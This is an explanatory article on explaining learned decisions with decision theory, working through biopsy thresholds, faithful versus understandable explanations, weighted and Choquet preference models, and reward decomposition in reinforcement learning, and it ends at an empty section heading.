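# Explaining learned decisions to people with decision theory and machine learning

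## What does it mean to explain a learned decision to a person?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of complex computer systems intelligible to people. The need for such explanations predates the term. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on blood infections, already had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). It worked through rules that its builders had written by hand, so it could answer a doctor's question by displaying the rule it had applied. Most current systems have no such rules. Their builders use an algorithm to fit a function to past cases, and that function may contain millions of numbers that mean nothing to a doctor.

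The fitted function is the *model*. It takes the facts about a case, called *features*, and returns a prediction or a recommended action. For example, it might take a patient's age and test results and return a risk of disease. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Explaining a learned decision means telling a person why the system produced a particular prediction or action, in terms that person can use.

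A prediction alone does not settle a decision. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a model that gives a man a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer, in a clinic where nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. Nobody there could tell whether he needs a biopsy (the removal of tissue for examination), so the model would be useless to them. To decide, they would also need to judge how bad it is to miss a cancer and how bad it is to do an unnecessary biopsy.

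### A biopsy decision

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, can express that view. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the theory's standard description of a decision. The decision-maker chooses from a set of actions, and exactly one of a set of possible states of the world is true. Each state has a probability. Each combination of an action and a state has a *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. A *signal* is anything the decision-maker sees before choosing, such as a test result, a prediction or an explanation, and it may change the probabilities.

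The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility, with each state weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = sum over all states of [probability of the state × utility of the action in that state]

The rule is that people ought to take the action with the highest expected utility. It makes faulty predictions about how they actually choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and some philosophers reject it even as advice.

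Guo and colleagues apply this to a physician deciding whether a patient should have an invasive biopsy. A version with only two features, the findings x1 and x2, can be checked by hand. Each finding is either present or absent, which makes four groups of patients, all equally common. A model has learned the risk of disease in each group. The risks here are invented, but the utilities are the ones Guo and colleagues use for demonstration. A biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. Not doing a biopsy is worth 0.5 either way, because without one nobody observes whether the patient was ill.

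| Findings | Risk of disease | Expected utility of biopsy | Expected utility of no biopsy | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | biopsy |
| x1 only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | no biopsy |
| x2 only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | no biopsy |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | no biopsy |

If the risk is p, a biopsy has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. Skipping the biopsy has expected utility 0.5 whatever p is. So a biopsy is right only when the risk exceeds 0.5, and the best policy is to do one when both findings are present and otherwise not.

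The threshold of 0.5 is much higher than a real clinic would accept. It treats a missed disease and a needless biopsy as equally bad, since the right biopsy gains 0.5 over doing nothing and the wrong one loses 0.5. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means judging a missed cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* calculates that the ratio is four to one at a threshold of 20%, and Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable for anyone to require a prostate cancer risk above 20% before having a biopsy.

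Suppose having no biopsy were worth 0.15 instead of 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.15, and patients with x1 only or x2 only should now have a biopsy too. The model, the risks in the table and the ranking of the outcomes all stay the same, with finding the disease still best and a needless biopsy still worst. An umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same structure. With a 60% chance of rain, and utilities of 5 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry without one, a person should take the umbrella (an expected utility of 5 against 4). If the utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the same order of preference, the person should leave it at home (4.4 against 4).

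A patient with only x1 who asks "why no biopsy?" may want to know both where the 0.4 came from and why it was not enough. An explanation of the model can answer only the first question. The second answer depends on the utilities, which somebody chose and the patient may disagree with.

### Explaining the model

The table of risks is an *interpretable model* because a person can follow its whole calculation, which is finding the right row. Few models used in hospitals would be this small. For their medical demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained a model on top of a neural network that processes chest radiographs, and nobody can tell by inspecting such a network why an image leads to a high risk. The usual remedy is a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. It may be a *feature attribution*, which scores each feature's share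 in the prediction, or a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes how the case would have to differ for the output to change. Martens and colleagues find some irony in adding another algorithm to explain an opaque one.

An interpretable model seems to avoid the problem because it is its own explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against taking the label "interpretable" on trust. For example, attention mechanisms are components of language-processing networks that weight some words of a text more heavily than others. Researchers had regarded them as interpretable by design until other researchers cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the networks reach their predictions. The claim that a model is interpretable is easy to verify for a table of four rows, but someone has to check it for anything larger.

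A *local* explanation covers one case, and a *global* explanation covers the whole model. For a patient with only x1, whose risk is 0.4, a correct local explanation is that x2 would add 0.5 to the risk and change the decision to a biopsy. For a patient with neither finding, x2 would add only 0.1 and would not change the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced one of the best-known post hoc methods in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that an explanation that is accurate near one case need not be accurate for the whole model. Post hoc explanations are typically local, according to *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), whereas a model small enough to take in at once serves as a global explanation of itself.

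All of this explains the model's prediction, not the disease itself. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from features that merely accompany the cause. Even if x1 raises the predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.4, x1 may not cause the illness, and a treatment that removes x1 may not help the patient.

### Faithful explanations that people do not understand

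*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and they object to the common habit of conflating the two. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. It is more useful to judge it by whether it is accurate enough for the cases at hand.

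Understanding is a further matter again, and the biopsy model shows how far it can come apart from faithfulness. Write 1 for a finding that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Then this formula reproduces the four risks exactly:

risk = 0.1 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.4·x1·x2

The equation is the most faithful explanation of the model possible. Yet a reader with little mathematics will probably compare the numbers in front of x1 and x2 and conclude that x2 hardly matters, because its number is only 0.1. For a patient who already has x1, this is badly wrong, because x2 raises the risk from 0.4 to 0.9 and reverses the decision. The last term, the product of the two findings, contains this information, but only someone who knows how to read such a term will find it. With thousands of features instead of two, even an expert could not find it. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code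 Predictions* (2021) gives that case as its example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) measured the gap. They showed 200 people explanations of two simple models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The models were transparent and the explanations exact, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them.

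When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 50% of people answered correctly after seeing the model itself, 53% after a counterfactual explanation, 68% after a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, and 85% after a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the features. People did much worse when it did not give enough information. The best result was with counterfactual explanations, where 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. For example, the bar chart did not show whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the risk, but most people who saw it answered as though it did. People who read too much into the bar chart or the model itself were also more confident than those who recognised the limits.

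About four in five participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, so the results apply better to patients than to engineers. The comparison between types of explanation is less reliable because each type had its own statements, and some may have been harder. But the finding that exact explanations of simple models leave many readers with false beliefs does not depend on that comparison.

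How much a person learns from an explanation also depends on what they already know. Wallis and Shortliffe noticed this with MYCIN, as they describe in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a chapter based on a 1982 paper. For one dangerous infection, the program recommended a combination of two drugs and could accurately cite the rule behind its advice. The rule did not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other. A specialist would know that, but a student who read the rule would not learn why one drug was insufficient. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the prototype gave a chain of two causal steps, then four when the user asked for more detail. It drew both answers from the same chain of reasoning and adjusted the detail to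 suit the user.

The opposite failure is an explanation that people understand perfectly but that is false. Martens and colleagues give the case of a refused borrower who is told the reason was "employment stability", although the model never used it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights sensible-looking words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to distrust the model and would make better decisions, even though everything the highlighting led them to believe about the model's reasoning was false. Guo and colleagues accordingly hold that properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. Whether a useful but false explanation is acceptable depends on what the person wanted it for.

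### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The physician wants to decide well about her patient, and she may know things that are not in the model. Suppose the system recommends a biopsy at a risk of 0.9, the explanation shows that the recommendation rests on both findings, and she knows that the test for x2 was faulty. If x2 is absent, the risk is 0.4 and the biopsy is a mistake. The explanation is useful because it lets her catch the error, which it can do only if it is faithful.

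The patient has to live with a decision they did not make. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports that people in this position need to contest the decision or seek recourse, which means finding out what they could do to get a different one. A patient with only x1 might want to know that x2 would have changed the advice, and ask to repeat that test. *Information That Matters* (2024) finds that existing explanations rarely meet the needs of the people these decisions affect.

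A developer looks for faults across all patients, so an explanation of one case is of limited help unless it points to a pattern. Guo and colleagues show that this work can also be framed as a decision problem, in which the action is choosing a corrected model and the utility is how accurately that model predicts new cases. Besides these three, there are managers, who are responsible for the system, and regulators, who audit it for fairness, safety and legal compliance.

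These purposes can conflict. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted explanations to help builders find errors, and to teach users, reassure them, and persuade them that unexpected advice was appropriate. Martens and colleagues likewise list both winning acceptance for a system and revealing its mistakes. Persuading the physician to follow a recommendation helps only if the recommendation was right. If x2 was a faulty result, a more persuasive explanation makes a needless biopsy more likely.

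Decision theory has three roles in explaining learned decisions. First, it provides a language for explanations. A system's designers can explain a biopsy by saying that the risk of 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.5, and can trace the threshold to the value placed on each outcome. Second, it helps to find strategies that people can carry out themselves. A physician can remember "biopsy if both findings are present", and with these utilities, this rule gives the same decisions as the full table of risks. Third, it provides a way to measure an explanation's value by how much the explanation raises the expected utility of the decisions people then make.

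## How can a choice between several goals be explained from the weights behind it?

The biopsy decision had one trade-off, between missing a disease and doing a needless procedure, but many decisions have more. A treatment may work well but have unpleasant side effects, or cost more than the patient can afford. Decision theory can handle such cases by giving each goal a weight, and a program that contains the weights can use them to explain its advice. Researchers first tried this in the 1980s, with models that experts built by hand.

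### Turning a calculation into sentences

In *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988) wanted to explain decision trees to physicians. A decision tree here has a branch for each action, and each branch divides into the possible outcomes with their probabilities and utilities. Human analysts could explain without mathematics why one branch had the highest expected utility, but computers could hardly do so.

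Their program first compares two branches to find what makes their expected utilities differ, such as an outcome that only one branch contains, or a probability or utility that is higher on one branch than its counterpart on the other. It then takes the most significant differences, selects a technique for explaining them, and builds a symbolic expression that justifies the choice. Finally, it converts the expression into English text that contains no formulas, probabilities or utilities.

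The biopsy example shows what a reader loses without numbers. For a patient with neither finding, a text of this kind might say that a biopsy is the worse choice because the disease is probably absent. The same sentence is true of a patient with only x1. But the first patient's risk is 0.1, while the second's is 0.4, not far below the threshold of 0.5, so the second patient might reasonably want another test before accepting the advice.

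Klein and Shortliffe (1994), in *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice*, dealt with choices between several goals. They used multiattribute value theory, which scores each option on every goal, multiplies each score by the goal's weight, and adds the results:

V(option) = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + … + wn·vn

Here v1 is the option's score on the first goal, from 0 to 1, and w1 is that goal's weight. The weights add up to 1. The formula has no probabilities because it treats each option's result as known.

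The method goes back to a thesis proposal by Klein (1987), *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, for a planned program called UTIL. Klein first interviewed twelve computer operators at IBM about what to do when a large file is waiting for a broken printer and the print queue is filling up. He asked them to rank the possible remedies and defend their rankings. They tended to mention only the goals on which the two options he was asking about differed. For example, when he asked one operator why waiting for the repair was better than installing a new printer, the man laughed and said "cost!" The same operator ranked copying the file to tape above waiting because tape was quick.

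Klein turned this habit into a procedure. When a user asked WHY, UTIL would:

1. Check whether the chosen option is at least as good as its rival on every goal and better on some. If it is, say so and stop.
2. Otherwise, subtract the rival's weighted score from the chosen option's weighted score on each goal.
3. Discard the goals on which the chosen option is not ahead.
4. Collect the remaining goals, largest difference first, until together they outweigh everything that counts against the choice.
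5. Present the goals collected.

In Klein's example, UTIL recommends moving the file to disk instead of printing it on expensive paper. Disk is ahead by 0.12 on material cost and 0.08 on the time it takes to clear the queue, but behind by 0.15 on the user's waiting time. The advantage in material cost alone does not outweigh the longer wait, so the program gives both material cost and clearing time as its reasons. It does not mention the wait, although that is the largest single difference between the two options. Klein intended WHY to give only the case in favour. A user who wants the other side has to ask WHY NOT and name the rival option, and the answer then includes the main points for both.

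Klein wanted his explanations to convince users and help them find mistakes in the model, but he had not yet tested whether users understood them. His dialogues were hypothetical, and he said that he still had to implement the methods and try them on several examples. He also proposed that users who found a justification unconvincing should repair the model until it gave a convincing one. This is useful if the weights are wrong, but a user who has misunderstood the explanation may change weights that were right.

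Langlotz and colleagues claimed only that explanations like theirs "may be more persuasive and acceptable to clinicians". According to a grant record on Grantome, a later project on an explanation program called EQxQ planned to survey physicians and design a trial to measure how explanations affect patients' outcomes.

*An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* reports a controlled comparison in anaesthesia. Everyone used the same belief network, a model that calculates the probabilities of linked events, but only some people received explanations of its results. Those people diagnosed more accurately and were more confident. They were also more critical of the network, which would look like a failure if the explanations were meant to win acceptance. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Díez (2004) want explanations to help users reject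 a recommendation when it is wrong and persuade them to accept it when it is right. They found that developers seldom used explanation methods in real applications.

### Two treatments

Suppose a program has to recommend treatment A or treatment B. The numbers in this example are invented. A higher score is always better, so a high score on side effects means few side effects, and a high score on cost means a low cost.

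| Goal | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Weighted A | Weighted B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Side effects | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.64 | 0.62 | +0.02 |

The strongest reason for A is that it is more effective. "We recommend A because it works better" is therefore true, but a patient who hears only this will probably think A is clearly the better treatment. In fact, B's milder side effects cancel A's whole advantage in effectiveness, and A wins only because it is slightly cheaper. If B had scored 0.4 on side effects, as A did, A would have won by 0.17, and the one-reason explanation would have been the same.

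A small change in the weights can also change the result. If 0.05 of weight moves from effectiveness to side effects, making the weights 0.45 and 0.35, B wins by 0.64 to 0.62. Few patients could say whether effectiveness deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.45. A better explanation would be that the treatments are almost equal, that A works better but B is easier to tolerate, and that someone who minds side effects a little more should take B.

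Klein's WHY procedure does only slightly better than the single reason. Effectiveness alone does not outweigh side effects, since both weighted differences are 0.15, so the procedure adds cost as a second reason and reports two advantages of A and none of B. WHY NOT would mention side effects, but Klein chose words such as "slightly" and "much" from the difference between scores *before* weighting. Those differences are 0.3 for effectiveness, 0.5 for side effects and 0.1 for cost, so a patient would hear that B has the biggest advantage and might wonder why the program recommended A.

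The last column of the table avoids both problems because it shows every weighted difference and the total. Researchers who study agents trained by trial and error use a similar subtraction, called reward decomposition.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

Klein's planned program took its weights from people, who had to state or correct them. Many people find it easier to say which of two options they prefer. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, review the methods that recover a value function from such comparisons. If a patient prefers A to B, then A must have the higher value. With the scores above, the weights must satisfy

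0.3·w1 − 0.5·w2 + 0.1·w3 > 0

where w1, w2 and w3 are the weights of effectiveness, side effects and cost. Each further choice adds another inequality. A learning algorithm then looks for weights that agree with the choices as far as possible, because people are not perfectly consistent and there may be no weights that agree with all of them. Developers use the same principle with neural networks in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was part of the training of ChatGPT.

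Two research fields work on this problem with different aims. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, mainly tries to predict choices accurately across a population, often from large amounts of noisy data. Multi-criteria decision aiding helps one person or group with a particular decision and may have only a few examples to learn from. Its practitioners also assume that people form their preferences during the process rather than arriving with finished ones. Explanations therefore matter more in decision aiding, where Hüllermeier and Słowiński list convincing explanations among the things people expect of a model.

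The additive formula is popular in both fields because each goal contributes separately. It can be more flexible than in the treatment example. The method in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) learns a curve made of straight segments for each criterion (a goal on which people score the options). Relief from severe side effects could then count for more than relief from mild ones. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) presents a method that learns the value function and selects a small number of criteria at the same time. Using fewer criteria makes the explanation easier to follow and can also make the model more accurate on new cases.

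### When goals interact

In an additive model, a better score on one goal adds the same value whatever the scores on the others. This assumption is often false. For example, a low price does not make an ineffective treatment attractive.

The *Choquet integral* combines scores in a way that allows for this. It gives a weight to every set of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. *Learning monotone nonlinear models using the Choquet integral* (Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a job that requires both languages and programming. A candidate who knows French and Java may be worth much more than the sum of the two separate weights, because the skills complement each other. A candidate who knows Java and C may be worth less than the sum, because one programming language would be enough. The only restrictions are that the empty set has weight 0, the full set has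 weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set never reduces its weight. The last restriction ensures that a better score on any criterion never makes an option worse.

Return to the two treatments, and suppose the sets have these weights:

- effectiveness alone 0.3, side effects alone 0.3, cost alone 0
- effectiveness and cost 0.7, effectiveness and side effects 0.6, side effects and cost 0.3
- all three 1

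Effectiveness alone has a weight of 0.3 and cost alone has a weight of 0, but together they have a weight far greater than 0.3. The calculation of a treatment's value starts with its lowest score and works upwards. Each step multiplies the increase in score by the weight of the set of criteria that reach the new level.

Treatment A scores 0.4 on side effects, 0.6 on cost and 0.8 on effectiveness. All three criteria reach 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Cost and effectiveness both reach 0.6, which adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Only effectiveness reaches 0.8, which adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, for a total of 0.60. For treatment B, all three criteria reach 0.5 and only the side effects score reaches 0.9, so B's value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62, which now makes it the better treatment.

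The usual measure of a criterion's importance in such a model is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to a set. In this example, the Shapley values are 0.5 for effectiveness, 0.3 for side effects and 0.2 for cost, the same as the weights in the additive model that recommended A. A patient who saw only these numbers could not tell the two models apart, although they give opposite advice.

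With ten criteria, there are 1,024 sets to weight. A common restriction, which *CHOQOLATE* (2026) also describes, keeps only single criteria and pairs, which leaves 55. The averages are then easy to calculate exactly, and Labreuche and Fossier extended such exact calculations to models with a hierarchy of criteria. *CHOQOLATE* trains Choquet integrals as the part of a neural network that makes the prediction from concepts people can recognise.

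Allowing for interactions can make a model considerably more accurate. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with a Choquet integral, and compared the new method with others on nine datasets. After training on half of a dataset of car evaluations, it misclassified 3.8% of the remaining cars, compared with 13.6% for ordinary logistic regression. On a dataset of job applicants, the difference was only about one percentage point. Three other flexible methods were even more accurate on the cars, so accuracy alone is not a reason to prefer the Choquet integral. It is attractive because people can inspect the weights and interactions afterwards.

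### Do these models explain themselves?

Fallah Tehrani and colleagues support their claim that people can interpret the model with examples in which the learned importance and interaction values seem meaningful and plausible. These examples show that the values make sense to researchers who know the method, but not that a patient would understand them. Even specialists disagree about how readable such models are. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) rates a method built on the Choquet integral as only "medium" for interpretability, the same rating it gives a method built on a random forest, which combines the outputs of many separate models.

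A more basic difficulty is that the same choices may fit very different weights. Suppose we know only that a patient preferred A to B. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit this choice, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, where the first weight is for effectiveness and the third is for cost. The explanation given to the patient would be "you care most about effectiveness" with the first set and "you care most about cost" with the second. At least one of these statements must be false, even though both sets of weights predict the choice correctly.

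Interactions between goals make this worse. If every treatment in the data scored at least as well on cost as on effectiveness, we could not tell from the choices whether the patient values effectiveness for itself or only in combination with a low price, because effectiveness and the combination would always contribute the same amount. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues mention this problem, but point out that the rule that adding a goal to a set cannot lower the set's weight can sometimes resolve it. Decision aiding may provide only a few examples, and *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) warns that a very complex model learned from so few will not give satisfactory results.

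People may misread even correct weights, because a weight depends on the scale used for scoring as well as on how much someone cares about the goal. Suppose cost has a weight of 0.2, and its score runs from 0 for a price of $10,000 to 1 for a free treatment. A costs $4,000 and B costs $5,000, and saving $1,000 adds 0.02 to the value. Now suppose the scale runs only from B's price to A's, so that B scores 0 and A scores 1. For $1,000 to count as much as before against the other goals, the weight of cost has to fall to about 0.02. The weight is now nearly ten times smaller, although the patient's attitude to money hasn't changed.

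The average importance in a Choquet integral can mislead people in a similar way. In the example above, a lower price that raises A's cost score from 0.6 to 0.7 increases A's value by 0.04. But one that raises B's cost score from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change B's value, because B is not effective enough to benefit. A patient who sees that cost has an average importance of 0.2 may wrongly expect a lower price to improve either treatment.

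In an experiment by Xuan and colleagues, most people wrongly read a direction into a bar chart of importance, which suggests that such errors are common. The evidence is indirect because the models predicted disease and did not describe anyone's values. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) discusses using learned models to stand in for a person's own process of choosing, but does not establish whether showing people how the model works would change their decisions. If it did, explaining someone's preferences could change those preferences.

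### Reporting all the weights that fit

When several sets of weights fit a person's choices, decision-aiding methods can keep all of them instead of choosing one. *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning* (Słowiński, 2023) presents a family of such methods. Robust ordinal regression uses every value function that agrees with the person's choices, and separates the conclusions that hold for all of them from those that hold for only some. Extreme ranking analysis gives the best and worst rank that each option could have.

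In the treatment example, if the patient's only choice so far is A over B, the weights of effectiveness and cost could each be anything from 0 to 1, and the weight of side effects anything from 0 to 0.375. The program should report that it can't yet determine what matters most to this patient.

The program could then ask the patient to choose between two treatments with equal side effects, where one scores 0.3 higher on effectiveness and the other 0.5 higher on cost. If the patient chooses the more effective one, 0.3·w1 must be greater than 0.5·w3. The weight of effectiveness must now be above 0.43, while neither of the others can exceed 0.375. The program still cannot give exact weights, but it can tell the patient "effectiveness matters most to you" (on these scales), because this holds for every set of weights that fits the patient's choices.

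The program can now also make some recommendations safely. If one treatment scores 0.2 higher than another on effectiveness and 0.1 lower on side effects, at the same cost, it is better for this patient under all the remaining weights. If it scores only 0.1 higher on effectiveness and 0.2 lower on side effects, the better choice depends on which weights are right, so the program should ask another question before making a recommendation.

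Bayesian methods give each possible value function a probability. Besides a person's choices, they can use evidence such as how long the person took to answer and what they focused on, as in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025).

These methods protect people from advice that rests on an arbitrary choice of weights. They do less to prevent misreading, since a patient who misunderstands one weight will probably misunderstand a range of them. It would be safer to show how a weight affects the decision at hand, for example that saving $1,000 counts for 0.02 and that this accounts for all of A's lead.

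Experiments are needed to show whether patients understand that any better, but the field has been slow to run them. Hüllermeier and Słowiński write that decision aiding judges its success by user satisfaction, which is difficult to measure, and they recommend analysing robustness. They also hold that comparing methods by experiment would be ill-founded because nobody can measure how much the decision-maker has learned. This seems too pessimistic, since an experiment can test whether a person has understood an explanation even if it can't find "true" weights that the person is still forming. Researchers could show patients the comparison of A and B and ask which treatment the program would recommend if A's price rose from $4,000 to $6,000. The correct answer is B, which would score 0.62 to A's 0.60.

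## How can an agent trained by trial and error explain what it expects from its choice?

The program that chose between treatments A and B took their results as known. Many decisions come in a sequence, where the result of one choice is uncertain and affects the choices that follow. *Reinforcement learning* trains a program to make such decisions by trial and error. The program, called an *agent*, takes an action and receives a number called a *reward*. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Many agents choose actions using only estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

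### One number for each action

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for taking each action in each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

The biopsy decision becomes such a process if the physician can postpone part of it. Suppose she has found x1 but has not yet tested for x2. She can send the patient home, do a biopsy at once, or test for x2 and then decide. The four groups of patients are equally common, so half the patients with x1 also have x2. The rewards are the same utilities as before: 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy that does not, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Testing for x2 lowers the reward by 0.02, another invented number.

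The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = average of [r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …]

Here r0 is the immediate reward, r1 is the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The biopsy decision has only two steps, so we can set γ to 1 and ignore it. The three action values are:

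- send the patient home: 0.5
- biopsy at once: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65
- test first: −0.02 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.68

The last calculation assumes that the physician follows the best policy after the test, which is to do a biopsy only if x2 is present. Testing first has the highest value.

An agent that does not know the probabilities has to estimate these values from experience. In a common method called Q-learning, the agent adds the reward it has just received to the best action value in the new state, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards the result. Suppose its estimate for testing first is 0.60 and the next patient has x2. If the agent has already learned that a biopsy is then worth 0.9, it moves its estimate towards −0.02 + 0.9 = 0.88. Moving a tenth of the way gives 0.628. After many patients, the estimate should be close to 0.68.

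A patient who asks why the agent recommends the test could be told that 0.68 is more than 0.65. This describes the calculation correctly, but the patient still doesn't know whether testing first finds more disease, avoids more biopsies or costs less. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car swerving in a racing game. A spectator cannot tell from the action values whether the car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

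### Splitting the reward into named parts

Their solution, *reward decomposition*, is to split the reward into parts with meaningful names before training starts. The agent then learns a separate action value for each part. If Qc is the value for part c, the total is

Q(s, a) = sum over all parts of Qc(s, a)

We can explain why the agent prefers one action to another by subtracting one action's value from the other's, part by part. In the biopsy example, the reward could have three parts: 1 for finding the disease, 0.5 for avoiding a biopsy, and −0.02 for the test.

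| Part of the reward | Test first | Biopsy at once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Biopsy avoided | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Cost of the test | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.68 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

The patient can now see that testing first finds less disease, and that the agent recommends testing because it avoids biopsies. Of every 100 patients with x1, 65 have the disease. Immediate biopsies would find all 65. Testing first would find 45 and avoid 50 biopsies, but 20 of the people who avoided a biopsy would have the disease. Many patients would reject that trade-off, which they could not have seen from the numbers 0.68 and 0.65.

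A list of differences is hard to read when it has ten or more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the most important reasons for and against the choice. Suppose the chosen action differs from the alternative by +5, +3, +1, −4 and −2 on five parts of the reward.

1. Add up the drawbacks: 4 + 2 = 6.
2. Find the fewest advantages that together exceed this total, taking the largest first. An advantage of 5 is not enough, but 5 + 3 = 8 is. The positive reasons are +5 and +3.
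3. Remove the smallest of these reasons and add up the rest. This leaves 5.
4. Find the fewest drawbacks that together exceed 5. The drawback of 4 is not enough, so the negative reasons are −4 and −2.

The explanation leaves out only the +1. The drawbacks selected in steps 3 and 4 show why the agent needed both of its main advantages. Without the +3, the +5 would not have outweighed these drawbacks.

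Steps 1 and 2 are the same as Klein's procedure for answering WHY more than thirty years earlier, but his answer left out the drawbacks. According to Juozapaitis and colleagues, a 2009 method by Khan, Poupart and Black also left them out, and it needed longer explanations because it assumed the worst about every unmentioned part.

A minimal explanation can still mislead people about how close the decision was. Suppose the differences are +10, −3, −3 and −3. The +10 alone outweighs the drawbacks. Removing it in step 3 leaves 0, which a single drawback exceeds. The person therefore sees an advantage of 10 and a drawback of 3, although the action won by only 1. Showing the total difference as well would prevent this.

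### When the estimates are wrong

The table of biopsy values is correct because we calculated it from known probabilities. An agent's learned values may be wrong, and some ways of learning the parts produce errors even with unlimited training. One earlier method trains each part as though it alone controlled the agent's later actions. In the biopsy example, this method would learn a value of 0.65 for finding disease, as if every patient had a biopsy after the test, and 0.5 for avoiding biopsies, as if nobody had one. After subtracting the cost of the test, the total is 1.13, more than the best possible outcome is worth. A patient given this explanation would expect both benefits, although no policy can deliver them together.

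Juozapaitis and colleagues found this error in a small game where an agent moves around a grid collecting gold and treasure. An agent trained with the earlier method reached the square beside the treasure and then pushed against a wall until the game ended. The separate values showed that the agent estimated it could still collect both the treasure and some distant gold after hitting the wall, whereas taking the treasure would end the game. The explanation helped find the fault because it accurately described the agent's estimates, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a forecast of what the agent would collect.

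Juozapaitis and colleagues' method first finds the action with the highest *total* value, then updates every part of that value on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that this leads to the correct values if the agent stores a separate number for each state and action and tries each combination often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, which agents need when there are too many states to list. Networks can also introduce errors. In a moon-landing game, a network trained with the earlier method gave large positive values to parts of the reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. The researchers traced the error to the algorithm that adjusted the network, and doubted that anyone would have noticed it from the totals.

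### Why this plan and not another?

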